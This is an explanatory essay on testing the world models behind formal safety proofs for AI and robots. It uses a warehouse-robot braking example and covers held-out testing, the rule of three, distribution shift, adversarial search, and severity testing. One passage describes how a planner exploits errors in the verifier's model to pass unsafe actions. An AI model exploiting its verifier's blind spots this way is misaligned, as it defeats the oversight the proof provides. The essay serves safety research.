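# Testing a safety-verification model by searching for predictions that reality contradicts

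## Why a safety proof depends on its model of the world

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property, for instance that a program never reads memory outside its own, or that a train never passes a red signal. A proof covers every case that satisfies its premises, while a test covers only the cases somebody tried, so engineers use proofs when a failure could kill people. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) lists obstacle avoidance for ground robots, railway systems and the airborne collision avoidance system ACAS X among the applications of the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

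Some researchers want proofs of this kind for advanced AI. A proof about a machine that acts in the world needs a mathematical description of that world, called the *verification model*. The proof doesn't show that this description is right, so evidence for that has to come from elsewhere. One possible source is a deliberate search, by people or AI systems, for cases where the model's predictions are wrong. Such a search matters more when more of the guarantee depends on the model.

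### The parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. The world model, or verification model, is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces assurance that the system meets the specification, ideally as a certificate that other people can audit. From strongest to weakest, this assurance can be a full proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a limit that improves as the computation runs longer.

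A programmer can prove from the code alone that a robot's controller sends the brake command whenever the range sensor reads less than 1.2 m, because that property relates only the controller's inputs to its outputs. Proving that the robot then stops in time also requires a world model, a mathematical description of the brakes, the wheels and the floor. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore define the verifier's guarantee as one that holds with respect to the world model. They add a separate condition that the model should cover all the future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification and, where feasible, allow too many possible outcomes rather than too few.

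A small proof makes the dependence visible. In the logic that Platzer presents, a safety claim has the form P → [α]Q: if P is true at the start, then Q is true after every run of α. Here α is a short program that mixes discrete steps with differential equations, and it stands in for the physical system. Platzer's example is a ball that starts at height H, falls, and bounces. The claim is that it always stays between the ground and H. This sounds obvious, and it is false as it stands, since a ball that starts with an upward velocity will rise above H. To get a statement he can prove, Platzer adds that the ball starts at rest, that gravity pulls downward, and that a bounce costs the ball no speed. (No real ball bounces like that. He chose the value to keep the notation short, and notes that more general versions also hold.)

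So the theorem is conditional. It assumes the formulas to the left of the arrow, and also that nothing α leaves out, such as wind or a child kicking the ball, affects the ball's motion. The prover checks that the conclusion follows from these assumptions, but it can't check whether they hold for a real ball.

### A robot that brakes too late

A hypothetical warehouse robot travels at 3 m/s and must never touch an obstacle. If the coefficient of friction between its wheels and the floor is μ, hard braking slows it at μg, where g is 9.81 m/s², so it stops from speed v in a distance of v²/(2μg). In the verification model, μ is at least 0.4 wherever the robot goes, so the longest stopping distance is 9/(2 × 0.4 × 9.81), or about 1.15 m. The controller brakes as soon as an obstacle is 1.2 m away. From this model, a verifier can validly prove that the robot always stops with at least 5 cm to spare.

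Mopping the floor lowers the coefficient of friction to 0.2. The stopping distance doubles to about 2.3 m, and the robot reaches the obstacle while still moving at roughly 2 m/s. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to the wet floor because it assumes that μ is at least 0.4.

The model can fail because a number in it is wrong or because it leaves out a variable. For example, the formula assumes that the brakes act immediately. A delay of a tenth of a second would add 30 cm to the stopping distance, enough for a collision even on a perfectly dry floor. Reading the proof more carefully would reveal neither problem. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) argues that, for controlled machines in general, only measurements can show whether a model faithfully represents the actuators and the environment.

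The remedy in that paper is a monitor, software that compares successive measurements with the changes the model allows and triggers a fallback at the first violation. Monitors are useful, but one would do little for this robot. It could detect a slippery floor only once the robot brakes, when the robot has 1.2 m left and needs 2.3 m to stop, so wet floors have to be identified earlier. The paper's assurance has the same limit, since it says a violation is recoverable *in the model* if the fallback starts when the violation does.

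*Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) expresses this dependence as M, EC ⊨ P, which means that property P holds of model M under execution conditions EC. To validate the model, engineers check whether the conditions in the proof match those in an experiment, within stated tolerances. They check each segment of activity and then the segments strung together, since small departures can add up. If everything matches, the property transfers to the execution. For the robot, one condition is "μ is at least 0.4", and an experiment on a dry floor on Tuesday confirms it only for the floor as it was that day.

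The same problem arises outside robotics and AI. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argued that engineers can check with high confidence whether a program solves its equations correctly, but that the major bottleneck is finding out whether the equations fit the physical events.

### What counts as a wrong prediction

A *mismatch* is a case where the outcome contradicts the verification model's prediction. The amount of evidence needed to contradict a prediction depends on its form.

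A deterministic model predicts exactly one outcome for each starting state. With μ fixed at 0.4, it predicts that the robot will stop at 1.147 m, and a stop at 1.10 m contradicts it. Almost every measurement would be a mismatch by that standard, so the model's users need to state a tolerance in advance and count only the errors that exceed it.

A single surprising outcome rarely refutes a probabilistic model. It can do so only if the model gave that outcome zero probability. Suppose the model gives the robot a 99% chance of stopping within 1.15 m each time. Over a hundred independent stops, the chance of at least one longer stop is about 63%, so a single long stop in that series is no evidence of error. Five long stops would together be evidence of error, because if the model were right, five or more would occur in only about three in a thousand such series.

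The braking model in the warehouse example has a third, set-valued form, which allows every stop up to 1.15 m without assigning probabilities to them. A single stop at 1.3 m would refute it, but even a thousand stops at 0.6 m would not. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism and use it when they don't know enough to assign probabilities. For example, Platzer remarks that nobody knows when the car in front will brake, so the model allows braking at any time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. The model would include a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would have to show that the specification holds for all of them.

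A model can also mix these approaches by using a *credal set*, which is a set of probability distributions. For example, it might put the chance of a long stop somewhere between 1% and 3%. An observed frequency contradicts the model only if it is implausible under every distribution in the set, and showing that takes more data than refuting any single distribution would.

### Soundness and accuracy

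A model is *sound* if the outcomes it allows always include what really happens, even if they also include many that never happen. It is *accurate* if its predictions are close to what really happens. A model can have either property without the other.

Suppose the engineers lower their assumption about friction from 0.4 to 0.05. The longest allowed stop grows to about 9.2 m. The new model is sound on wet floors and most icy ones, but it is nearly useless for predicting where the robot will stop. A proof that uses it will hold, but the robot must stay more than nine metres from everything, so in most warehouses it could not leave its dock. Now suppose they instead build a model that predicts every stop on a dry floor to the centimetre and has no representation of water. Its average error over a year might be tiny, but it is unsound. The proof is needed most when the floor is wet, and it fails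 there because the model leaves out water.

A safety proof depends on the direction of its model's errors, which an average over all errors hides. If the model rules out something that can happen, the proof no longer guarantees safety, whereas allowing something that can't happen makes the proof less useful.

Soundness also has a definition for models that simplify the world, as every usable model does. A simplified model groups many real states under one description, such as "floor dry" or "floor wet". Suppose an observer describes the real system in these simplified terms before and after it takes a step. Dalrymple and colleagues call the model a sound abstraction if the second description is always among the outcomes the model allows after one step from the first.

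Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for a model that is sound only most of the time. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, then the real system should satisfy the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over ten thousand steps, this bound is about 99% if ε is one in a million and about 37% if ε is one in ten thousand. Using the bound requires a value of ε that holds in the situations the system's own actions bring about, which may differ from those in which ε was measured.

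### Why nobody can prove the model true

The obvious wish at this point is to verify the model too. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that for natural systems this is impossible. They had groundwater and geochemical models in mind, some of which served to justify the long-term safety of nuclear waste sites. (By "verify" they meant establishing that a model is true, which is a different thing from proving a theorem about it.)

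They argue that a statement can be proved true only in a closed system, where the meanings of the symbols settle everything. In their example, an author says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but she is out, so the statement looks false until we learn that her mother has died. She had stated her intent truthfully but had not allowed for such an event. Models of nature are open in the same way, because modellers know the input parameters only incompletely, average over fine structure, and use measurements that depend on further assumptions about instruments and conditions.

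This causes trouble whichever way a test comes out. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the model or in one of the auxiliary assumptions. If the warehouse robot takes 1.56 m to stop, the floor may have a coefficient of 0.29, or the floor may be fine and the speedometer may have shown 3 m/s when the robot was doing 3.5. When a prediction succeeds, the position is in one respect worse, because different models can yield the same output and two errors can cancel. To conclude that the model is true because its prediction came true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. (On a sunny day the author may stay home and revise anyway.)

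The practical evidence in Oreskes and colleagues' notes is at least as troubling as their logical argument. They cite a review of five after-the-fact audits of groundwater models, which found that none of the models had predicted the future accurately, although all had matched past data. Typically, they write, either the modellers had misconceived the system or the system had changed in ways they did not anticipate. The sample is small and comes from one field. But the second cause, a change in the system after the model was fitted, is the same problem as in the mopped floor example, and it would be more common with an AI system that changes its surroundings as it works. Oreskes and colleagues thought their conclusion probably extended to many "biological, economic, and artificial intelligence models".

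On their account, a model can only be confirmed, and confirmation is partial and comes in degrees. More observations, and more varied ones, make it more probable that the model is free of flaws, but no number of them can prove it. The modeller has to show how far the model corresponds to the world and where it does not. Not everyone adopted these terms. Rykiel (1996), surveying ecology two years later, found that some authors considered validation essential, some considered it impossible, and others held that a model can only be invalidated.

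This argument applies even more strongly to safety proofs than to groundwater models. Soundness is a claim about every case, so one clear failure disproves it, but no finite number of successes can prove it. That is a reason to search for failures, but not to stop using models, because any other argument that a machine is safe also relies on beliefs about the world, which are usually less explicit.

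### Adequacy for a purpose

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, goes further than Oreskes and colleagues and argues that evaluators should not even aim to confirm a model. Modellers usually know from the outset that their model is false, because they idealised and left things out on purpose. Calling the model confirmed because it fits some observations also gives unwarranted credit to its other results. Parker proposes that evaluators instead test the hypothesis that the model is *adequate for a purpose*.

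She defines adequacy in a weaker and a stronger sense. A model is adequate in an instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. It is adequate in a context of use if, across uses of a given type, it is very likely to achieve the purpose. A type of use is defined by the users, their method and a range of circumstances. Her example is a model of storm surge, the local rise of the sea near a hurricane, used to predict whether the water will pass a dangerous level at certain places within 48 hours. The model is adequate in a context of use if forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, using their normal method in normal conditions and in a climate like today's, would very likely get the answer right.

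A verification model is adequate if it is accurate enough, in the respects and conditions that matter, for the safety claim that rests on it. The warehouse model is adequate for a dry hall but not for a loading bay where rain blows in. It can also be wrong and still be adequate. On a floor with μ at 0.39, the robot needs about 1.18 m to stop, which contradicts the model but harms nobody because the controller brakes at 1.2 m. A model's *declared envelope* is the stated range of conditions within which somebody claims that it holds. Without one, nobody can tell which failures count against the claim.

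According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), climate researchers gave less weight to some of the latest generation of climate models, or excluded them, when estimating future warming, but kept them when estimating certain other quantities. Judging the models separately for each purpose was more useful than giving each one a single grade.

Parker's account also shows why adequacy is hard to test. The direct test is to sample uses of the relevant type and see whether the purpose is achieved, but often nobody wants to do that. Scientists with a model of how radioactive material would spread from a local reactor do not want to wait for a breach. They can test the model indirectly, on the spread of other materials in other places, but if those places are flat and the reactor sits among hills, success there supports the model only weakly. Safety proofs for powerful AI face the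 same problem, because the conditions that matter most are ones that nobody should create as a test.

The philosopher Joel Katzav argued that for climate models the standard is so demanding that evaluators can seldom tell whether a model meets it. Parker replies that they can choose an easier purpose, such as showing what is possible instead of what will happen. Set-valued models do the same, because a modeller who cannot predict the stopping distance may still be able to bound it. Parker admits that evaluators may still be unsure whether a model is adequate for anything they care about. A safe bound may also be too loose to be useful.

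*A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis, 2026) makes a narrower criticism, that the standard can be a poor tool when the people who generate data are separate from the people who use them. The paper is about models of data in microbiome research, so its argument applies to verification models only by analogy. Still, the team that builds a verification model may never meet the people who rely on it to deploy a system. Those people would then have to learn from the declared envelope what they could otherwise have learned by talking to the team.

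### The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis

The most ambitious claim in this field that a world model can be adequate comes from David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, who writes online as davidad. His *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* sketches a plan in which people and AI systems would build a formal model of the world, train an AI policy against it, and prove limits on what the policy does. The first step depends on an assumption he calls the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis. It holds that people can feasibly train a purely descriptive and predictive world model that "specifies enough critical dynamics accurately enough to end the acute risk period", and that a group of humans can fully understand this model in the sense that people understand existing science. The acute risk period is the time during which somebody could still cause a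 catastrophe with unsafe AI.

The model would be "infra-Bayesian", by which he mainly means that it would use credal sets. He once objected that no formal model can prove anything about the real world, because a model is not the world it describes. He now finds it plausible that people can build good enough models, though probably only by using credal sets to represent uncertainty that is hard to express as a single probability. In March 2024 he marked the post as largely outdated by his later programme, Safeguarded AI, which he still considers the same kind of architecture.

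In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation that davidad proofread, Kolly and Segerie write that the set of world models has to be large enough that reality is not too far from it. This requirement is weaker than soundness, because a proof that covers every model in the set does not necessarily cover a reality just outside it, unless the proof has a margin, like the robot's 5 cm. They expect that the model would have to cover everything from quantum chemistry upward, and they consider it unclear how much of the biosphere and human civilisation it must include. They say that credal sets help with known uncertainties but do not solve the problem of things that nobody thought of.

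Supporting the hypothesis would require several separate findings. The model would have to contain the processes through which an AI system could do serious harm. This is the hardest test to design because it looks for missing variables. Observed outcomes would also have to fall within what the model allows, including in the unusual situations that a capable policy would steer towards. A comment under davidad's post warns that whatever is able to find the policy also puts adversarial pressure on the theorem. For example, a robot rewarded for speed will cut through the loading bay if the model wrongly treats the bay as dry. The allowed set would also have to be tight enough for some useful policy to pass. Otherwise, the proof would permit only inaction, like a robot that has to stay in its dock. The claim about human understanding needs a separate test, such as whether reviewers catch errors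 planted in the model.

davidad wrote that if any of his hypotheses failed, the failure would be detectable before deployment, so that the attempt would be a flop and not a catastrophe. For Scientific Sufficiency this holds only if the tests are good enough to detect the failure. Three kinds are available. In a held-out test, evaluators set some cases aside while they build the model and later compare its predictions with what happened in those cases. In an adversarial search, people or AI systems choose cases in order to make the model fail, and often use the results of earlier cases to pick the next. A track record is a scored history of predictions that somebody fixed before anyone knew the outcomes.

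## What held-out tests show about a model

In a held-out test, evaluators draw situations at random from some distribution and count how often the model's predictions don't match reality. They don't need to understand how the model works, and they don't need more cases for a larger model, just as a poll of a thousand voters is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. Because the builders never saw the cases, they can't have fitted the model to them.

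### The rule of three

Suppose the warehouse robot makes N stops, each drawn independently from the same distribution, and every stop falls within the distance that the model allows. Let p be the unknown probability that a stop exceeds that distance. The chance of a clean series, in which no stop exceeds it, is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls as p rises and reaches 5% when N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −2.996, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, this happens at roughly p = 3/N. If p were any larger, fewer than one series in twenty would be clean. Evaluators who see a clean series therefore take 3/N as a 95% upper bound on the error rate, which is 0.1% after 3,000 clean tests.

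Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who report series of operations without a death or complication. A surgeon with no complications in 50 operations can only rule out complication rates above about 6%.

The 95% is easy to misread. It isn't the probability that the model errs at most 0.1% of the time, because that also depends on how plausible a good model was beforehand. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a cautious way to bring in prior beliefs: the assessor commits to only a few of them and calculates with the most pessimistic prior that fits. Take an assessor who gives even odds that the error rate is at most one in 100,000 and commits to nothing else. The most pessimistic prior puts the other half of the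 probability just above 0.1%, where a bad model has its best chance of passing. After 3,000 clean tests, this assessor can be 95% confident in the 0.1% claim. One who started at 10% instead of 50% would reach only 68%. (*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes the opposite complaint about cautious bounds, that they can backfire in later decisions, and recommends stating one's full beliefs instead.)

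For a model that is sound only most of the time, the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ also requires an error rate, ε. Supporting an ε of one in a million, which gave a bound of 99% over ten thousand steps, would take about three million tests without an error.

All this assumes that the tests are independent. Three thousand stops on the same floor on one dry day are closer to a single test of that floor. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, treat successive decisions by a car's safety monitor as independent draws from a stable pattern of use, and concede that this is "only approximate, at best". But *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that, within its model of dependence, when no test fails, an assessor who assumes independence ends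 up about as confident as a cautious one who doubts it. Neither approach corrects for tests drawn from the wrong distribution.

### From the test distribution to deployment

The rule of three bounds the error rate *on the test distribution*. If situation s has frequency P(s) in the tests and Q(s) in deployment, and the model errs in s with probability e(s), then its error rate is the sum of P(s)e(s) over all situations in the tests and the sum of Q(s)e(s) in deployment. If no situation is more than k times as frequent in deployment as in the tests, the deployment error rate is at most k times the test error rate, so the bound for deployment is 3k/N.

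Suppose wet floors make up 0.1% of the warehouse robot's test stops but 10% of its stops once it starts serving the loading bay. Then k is 100, and 3,000 tests without an error support only the claim that the model is wrong at no more than 10% of stops in deployment. This caution is warranted because a model that fails on every wet floor has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, and it would be wrong at 10% of stops in deployment.

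If the tests include no icy floors but the robot will meet some, no finite k exists. The bound then gives no information about deployment, however large N is.

The calculation also assumes that e(s) is the same in both places, so the description of a situation must include everything that affects the outcome. If the evaluators record only "tile" or "concrete", and the owner waxes the tiles after the tests, k appears to be 1 but the bound is wrong.

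Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without an intervention by its test driver. They say its failure rate in the same conditions is probably less than one in a million miles. The confidence in that bound is about 63%, and the 95% upper bound is three failures in a million miles. But other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them, and the figure may then no longer hold. Dalrymple and colleagues advise assuming that the distribution *will* shift, since using powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations.

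When the deployment frequencies are known and stable, the remedy is to test in those proportions, which makes k equal to 1. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that engineers had done this for software in realistic industrial conditions, and that later use had borne out their predictions. They add that nobody knew how to use a reliability figure measured in one environment to predict the figure for another.

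### Situations that the tests miss

If a situation occurs at rate r in the test distribution, the probability that none of N independent tests includes it is (1 − r)ᴺ. For example, if one test in 10,000 involves a puddle, the probability that 2,000 tests include no puddles is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.82. Reducing that probability to 5% takes about 30,000 tests.

The rule of three still holds here. Two thousand tests without an error support an error rate of at most 0.15%, and a model that is wrong about every puddle errs in only 0.01% of cases on the test distribution. The error becomes a problem when the robot meets puddles far more often in use than in the tests. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, therefore measures the danger of accepting a model after N random tests as the probability of missing an error multiplied by the loss that error causes in use.

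### Why a planner changes the distribution

Seasons and customers can shift the deployment distribution, and so can the verified system itself. A planner uses the model to predict the result of each available action and takes the action with the best predicted result. That result can look best because the action is good or because the model is wrong about it.

Suppose the robot's planner compares 10,000 routes across the site. The fastest route that the model describes correctly takes 60 seconds. The model predicts 45 seconds for the shortcut through the wet loading bay, which it treats as dry. The planner therefore takes the shortcut on every trip, but evaluators who choose 2,000 routes at random will probably never try it (the chance of missing it is again 0.82). Here k is 10,000, so the bound 3k/N is 15, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

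Small random errors produce the same effect. Suppose all 10,000 routes really take 60 seconds, and the model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors, typically about a second. The shortest predicted time will be about 56 seconds, so the error on the chosen route is nearly four times the typical error.

Requiring a safety proof doesn't remove the problem, because the verifier relies on the same model. Although it rejects routes that the model correctly predicts are dangerous, it still approves dangerous routes that the model wrongly predicts are safe.

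The shift needn't be harmful. If the model is too pessimistic about a route, the planner avoids it, and the error causes some delay but no collisions. Aguilar Martín's experiments with game-playing programs include one game in which the planner's choices exposed errors that random tests had missed, and others in which they didn't.

If the builders draw the tests from the planner's own behaviour, they must let it act in the real world before anyone knows that the model is adequate. Salako and Muhammad mention a compromise by Bishop and colleagues in which a self-driving fleet expands in stages, and each stage of safe operation supports a somewhat stronger claim about the next. Even then, repairing the model changes the planner's choices. Once the builders have corrected the model's predictions about the loading bay, the planner chooses whichever route now has the best predicted outcome, and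 the old tests may contain few examples of that route.

### How long it takes to show a very low failure rate

Aircraft software has to meet much stricter limits than 0.1%. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for civil airliners. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

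Littlewood and Strigini ask how much a period without failures can show about a system's reliability. If failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, and the assessor has no prior opinion about it, then after t₀ hours without failure the probability of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). The system therefore has a 50% chance of running for as long again as it already has. To reach a median time to failure of 10⁹ hours, the assessor has to watch it run for 10⁹ hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. Prior beliefs can shorten the test, but only if they are already close to the conclusion. In one example, the assessor wants a median of a million hours after a thousand hours without failure, and must have believed before the test that the system had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours.

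In the same year, Butler and Finelli at NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by asking how long engineers would wait to see a failure. If a system has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years.

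Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough, because the common faults show up early and the ones that remain are rare. Butler and Finelli took data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over successive repairs, and assumed that the trend would continue. To meet the target, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Littlewood and Strigini saw similar diminishing returns in a command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing increased the estimated mean time to failure less than fourfold.

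Both papers are about software failures, but the same arithmetic applies to a verification model's mismatches. The tolerable rate may be higher for a model, since not every mismatch leads to an accident. However, Butler and Finelli's main exception, for systems that can be tested much faster than they receive inputs in use, is of little use here. They calculate that 16 days of testing would be enough for a system that receives one input a month, if engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, likewise accept that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, though the result depends on trusting the test equipment and whatever decides which answers are correct. Engineers can run a program a billion times on an emulator, but they need real floors to test a model of floors, because a simulated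 floor is another model.

Another possible approach is redundancy. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components fail independently, each with probability at most 1/n, both fail together with probability at most 1/n². Two verification models from separate teams might then justify a very low error rate, provided that the system acts only when both models classify an action as safe. Butler and Finelli object that someone has to show that the failures are independent. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independent failures would produce. And if two versions fail together once in 10⁷ hours, a century of testing will most likely show no joint failure. Separate teams of modellers could also share a blind spot, for example if neither has seen the loading bay in the rain.

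Not everyone accepts statistical claims about software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly at its highest safety level. By contrast, the aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote set no numerical requirements for software errors, because its drafters had no confidence in the available methods. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini replied to critics of probabilistic measures that nobody can decide which alternative practices work better without asking how often the resulting systems fail, which is a question about probabilities. They also denied ever having set a universal limit, such as 10⁻⁴, on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can do. This seems right, and it suggests that testing may show less about an AI system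 that acts in many unfamiliar settings.

### Used tests and flattering averages

A held-out set loses its value as the builders learn from it. Suppose they submit 20 versions of a model, each with an error rate just above 0.1%, and test each version on its own 3,000 cases. Each version has a 5% chance of passing all its tests, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%. If the builders fix all 20 versions in advance, they can correct for this by changing the 3 in the rule of three to about 6, even if all the versions share one set of tests. No such correction works if they study the failures and patch the model case by case, because a model that stores the 3,000 right answers would pass every time. The pipeline that Aguilar Martín examined used the same examples to correct each model and to decide whether to accept it.

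Fresh cases solve this, but they require more testing. In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright consider what evaluators should require after a test has exposed a fault and programmers have removed it. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in one except to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. Even discarding the earlier failure-free tests and restarting the count from zero may not be cautious enough, because the failure is a reason to expect more faults.

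The choice of score matters as much as the choice of cases. Suppose one model's predictions are off by 1 cm at every stop, and another's are exact at 999 stops in 1,000 but a metre too short at the remaining one. The proof leaves a margin of only 5 cm, so the second model causes a collision even though its average error is a tenth of the first's. Evaluators can catch such errors by deciding in advance which ones would break the proof, here any stop at least 5 cm longer than predicted, and counting them. The rule of three then applies to the count.

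Such a count requires records that distinguish kinds of error. Salako and Muhammad give a made-up log of 50,000 decisions by a car's safety monitor, with two false alarms and two missed hazards. If the log recorded only "four failures", the assessor couldn't tell whether all four were missed hazards. They show that even deliberately cautious calculations from such coarse data can be dangerously optimistic. Records for a verification model need to show whether an outcome fell outside what the model allowed or the model merely allowed too much.

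### Estimating a rate

Held-out tests can measure how often the model is wrong, which a search for failures can't do. If 3 of 3,000 randomly drawn stops exceed the allowed distance, the best estimate of the error rate is 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.02% to 0.3%. Someone searching for failures by pouring water on the floor might produce three long stops in an afternoon. That would prove the model unsound, but the owner still wouldn't know whether the robot will meet such a floor every day or once in ten years. If the search produced no long stops, the 3/N bound wouldn't apply, because the cases weren't drawn at random. The strength of the evidence would instead depend on the search's detection power, its chance of finding a serious error if one exists.

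The model's owner needs the error rate to decide whether an error is worth repairing, to compare two imperfect models, or to calculate the bound for a model that is only mostly sound. Random draws provide an estimate of this rate without relying on anyone's skill at guessing where the model is weak.

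## What a search for wrong predictions shows

A search for wrong predictions relies on that skill, but the tester can also learn from each result. If the warehouse robot needs 1.12 m to stop on a damp patch, close to the model's 1.15 m limit, she tries a wetter one. A dozen stops chosen this way can expose an error that 2,000 random stops would probably miss.

One confirmed wrong prediction refutes the claim that a model is always right. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, apply this to programs that learned chess from records of games. They call a program sound if, after any legal sequence of moves, it picks a legal move whenever one exists. Picking an illegal move in even one such case therefore proves the program unsound, however high its average accuracy.

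The safety claim may still hold when a prediction is wrong. For example, a floor with μ at 0.39 contradicts the robot's model without causing a collision. Only *consequential* mismatches matter, meaning those that lie within the declared envelope and are large enough to break the safety claim.

A search that finds no consequential mismatch is harder to interpret. There may have been none to find, or the tester may have overlooked a relevant factor, such as water. The result supports the model only as far as the search was likely to detect such a mismatch if one existed.

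### Corroboration and severe testing

The philosopher Karl Popper asked the same question about scientific theories. In *Corroboration, or How a Theory Stands Up to Tests* (1959), he calls a theory corroborated as long as it stands up to severe tests. Being unrefuted isn't enough, since anyone can construct any number of theories that fit a given set of observations. The severity of the tests also matters more than the number of successes. Popper considers "all crows are black" less well corroborated than Millikan's value for the charge of the electron, despite the many black crows people have seen, because Millikan's value has faced harder tests. He adds that once a theory is well corroborated, further successes count for little unless they come from a new field of application. By that standard, the robot's first stop on a steel ramp corroborates the model more than its hundredth stop on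 dry concrete, which adds almost nothing.

For Popper, corroboration is a report of how a theory has fared so far, not a probability. Evidence counts towards it only if it comes from sincere attempts to overthrow the theory, and he admitted that no formula can capture sincerity. This is a problem for anyone who has to rely on a search report, because even a sincere tester who has never thought of water will not test the model on a wet floor.

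Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, asks instead what the test could have found. Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, starts from the minimal rule that agreement between a claim and the data is "bad evidence, no test" if the method had little or no chance of finding flaws in the claim. Her full requirement is that the data agree with the claim and that the claim would very probably have done worse on the test if it were false. She argues that Popper needed the second part but couldn't assert it, because saying that a test would probably have exposed a false theory means calling the test reliable, and his rejection of induction left him no grounds for that.

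Mayo (2004) had already proposed that a test indicates an error is absent if it would very probably have detected the error but did not. For a search that either finds a mismatch or doesn't, this requires high detection power.

The same data can test some claims severely and others poorly. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) gives the example of 100 temperature readings from a body of water, with an average of 152°F and a standard error of one degree. If the true mean were 154°F, the average would have been above 152°F about 98% of the time, so the claim that the mean is below 154°F has passed a severe test. The corresponding probability is only 84% for the claim that the mean is below 153°F, and 50% for the claim that it is below 152°F. Similarly, a search of the robot's model can give good evidence against errors of half a metre but none against errors of 5 cm. Since the proof leaves a margin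 of 5 cm, the testers need instruments and test cases that would reveal an error of that size.

### Objections from Bayesian statisticians

Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, agree that severity matters but think Mayo's definition omits several things, including the riskiness of the prediction. They borrow an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which one theory predicts three days of rain in Turin next month and another predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh. Success would be far more impressive for the second theory, yet Mayo's requirement doesn't include how specific a hypothesis is. Mayo replies that a hypothesis is risky only in relation to a test, and that the test's error probabilities already reflect the risk.

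This objection matters less for verification models than for scientific theories. A model that allows any stopping distance up to 9.2 m predicts little, but a safety proof can still rely on it, even if the proof then requires the robot to stay in its dock.

Another objection, from van Dongen and colleagues, is that a test is severe only relative to a named competitor. Suppose the claim is that 90% of swans are white. One white swan is enough to reject the rival claim that all swans are black, but it is very little evidence against the rival claim that fewer than 80% are white. Mayo answers that the right competitor is the claim's denial, which includes every other percentage, and that ruling out one weak rival doesn't rule out the rest.

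The claim that the robot's model has no consequential mismatch could be false because of wet floors, worn tyres, heavy loads, slow brakes or something nobody has listed. A search might have 99% power to detect errors involving wet floors and none to detect errors involving slow brakes. A single figure for detection power is therefore an average over some assumed mix of errors, and testers should state that mix.

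The deepest disagreement is about what counts as evidence once the results are in. Many Bayesians accept the likelihood principle, which says that evidence depends only on the probability of the observed data under each hypothesis, not on other results the test might have given. Van Dongen and colleagues see severity as valuable mainly when planning an experiment, where risky predictions raise the expected strength of the evidence. Mayo objects that the Bayes factor, the ratio of the data's probabilities under two hypotheses, is the same whether someone stated the hypothesis in advance or constructed it to fit the results.

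Bayesians and Mayo mostly agree about a search that finds nothing. If a mismatch exists, the probability of finding nothing is one minus the detection power, so a Bayesian has to use the same number as Mayo. They could still disagree if a company ran twenty searches and published only the ones that found nothing. A Bayesian can account for this selection by calculating the probability of a report selected that way, but only after learning that the selection took place.

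*Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* points out that if evaluators accept claims above a fixed level of severity, their verdicts need not converge as the data grow. To get convergence, they have to raise the threshold as the sample grows. This matters most to evaluators who plan to keep testing for years.

### How far a clean search lowers the probability of an error

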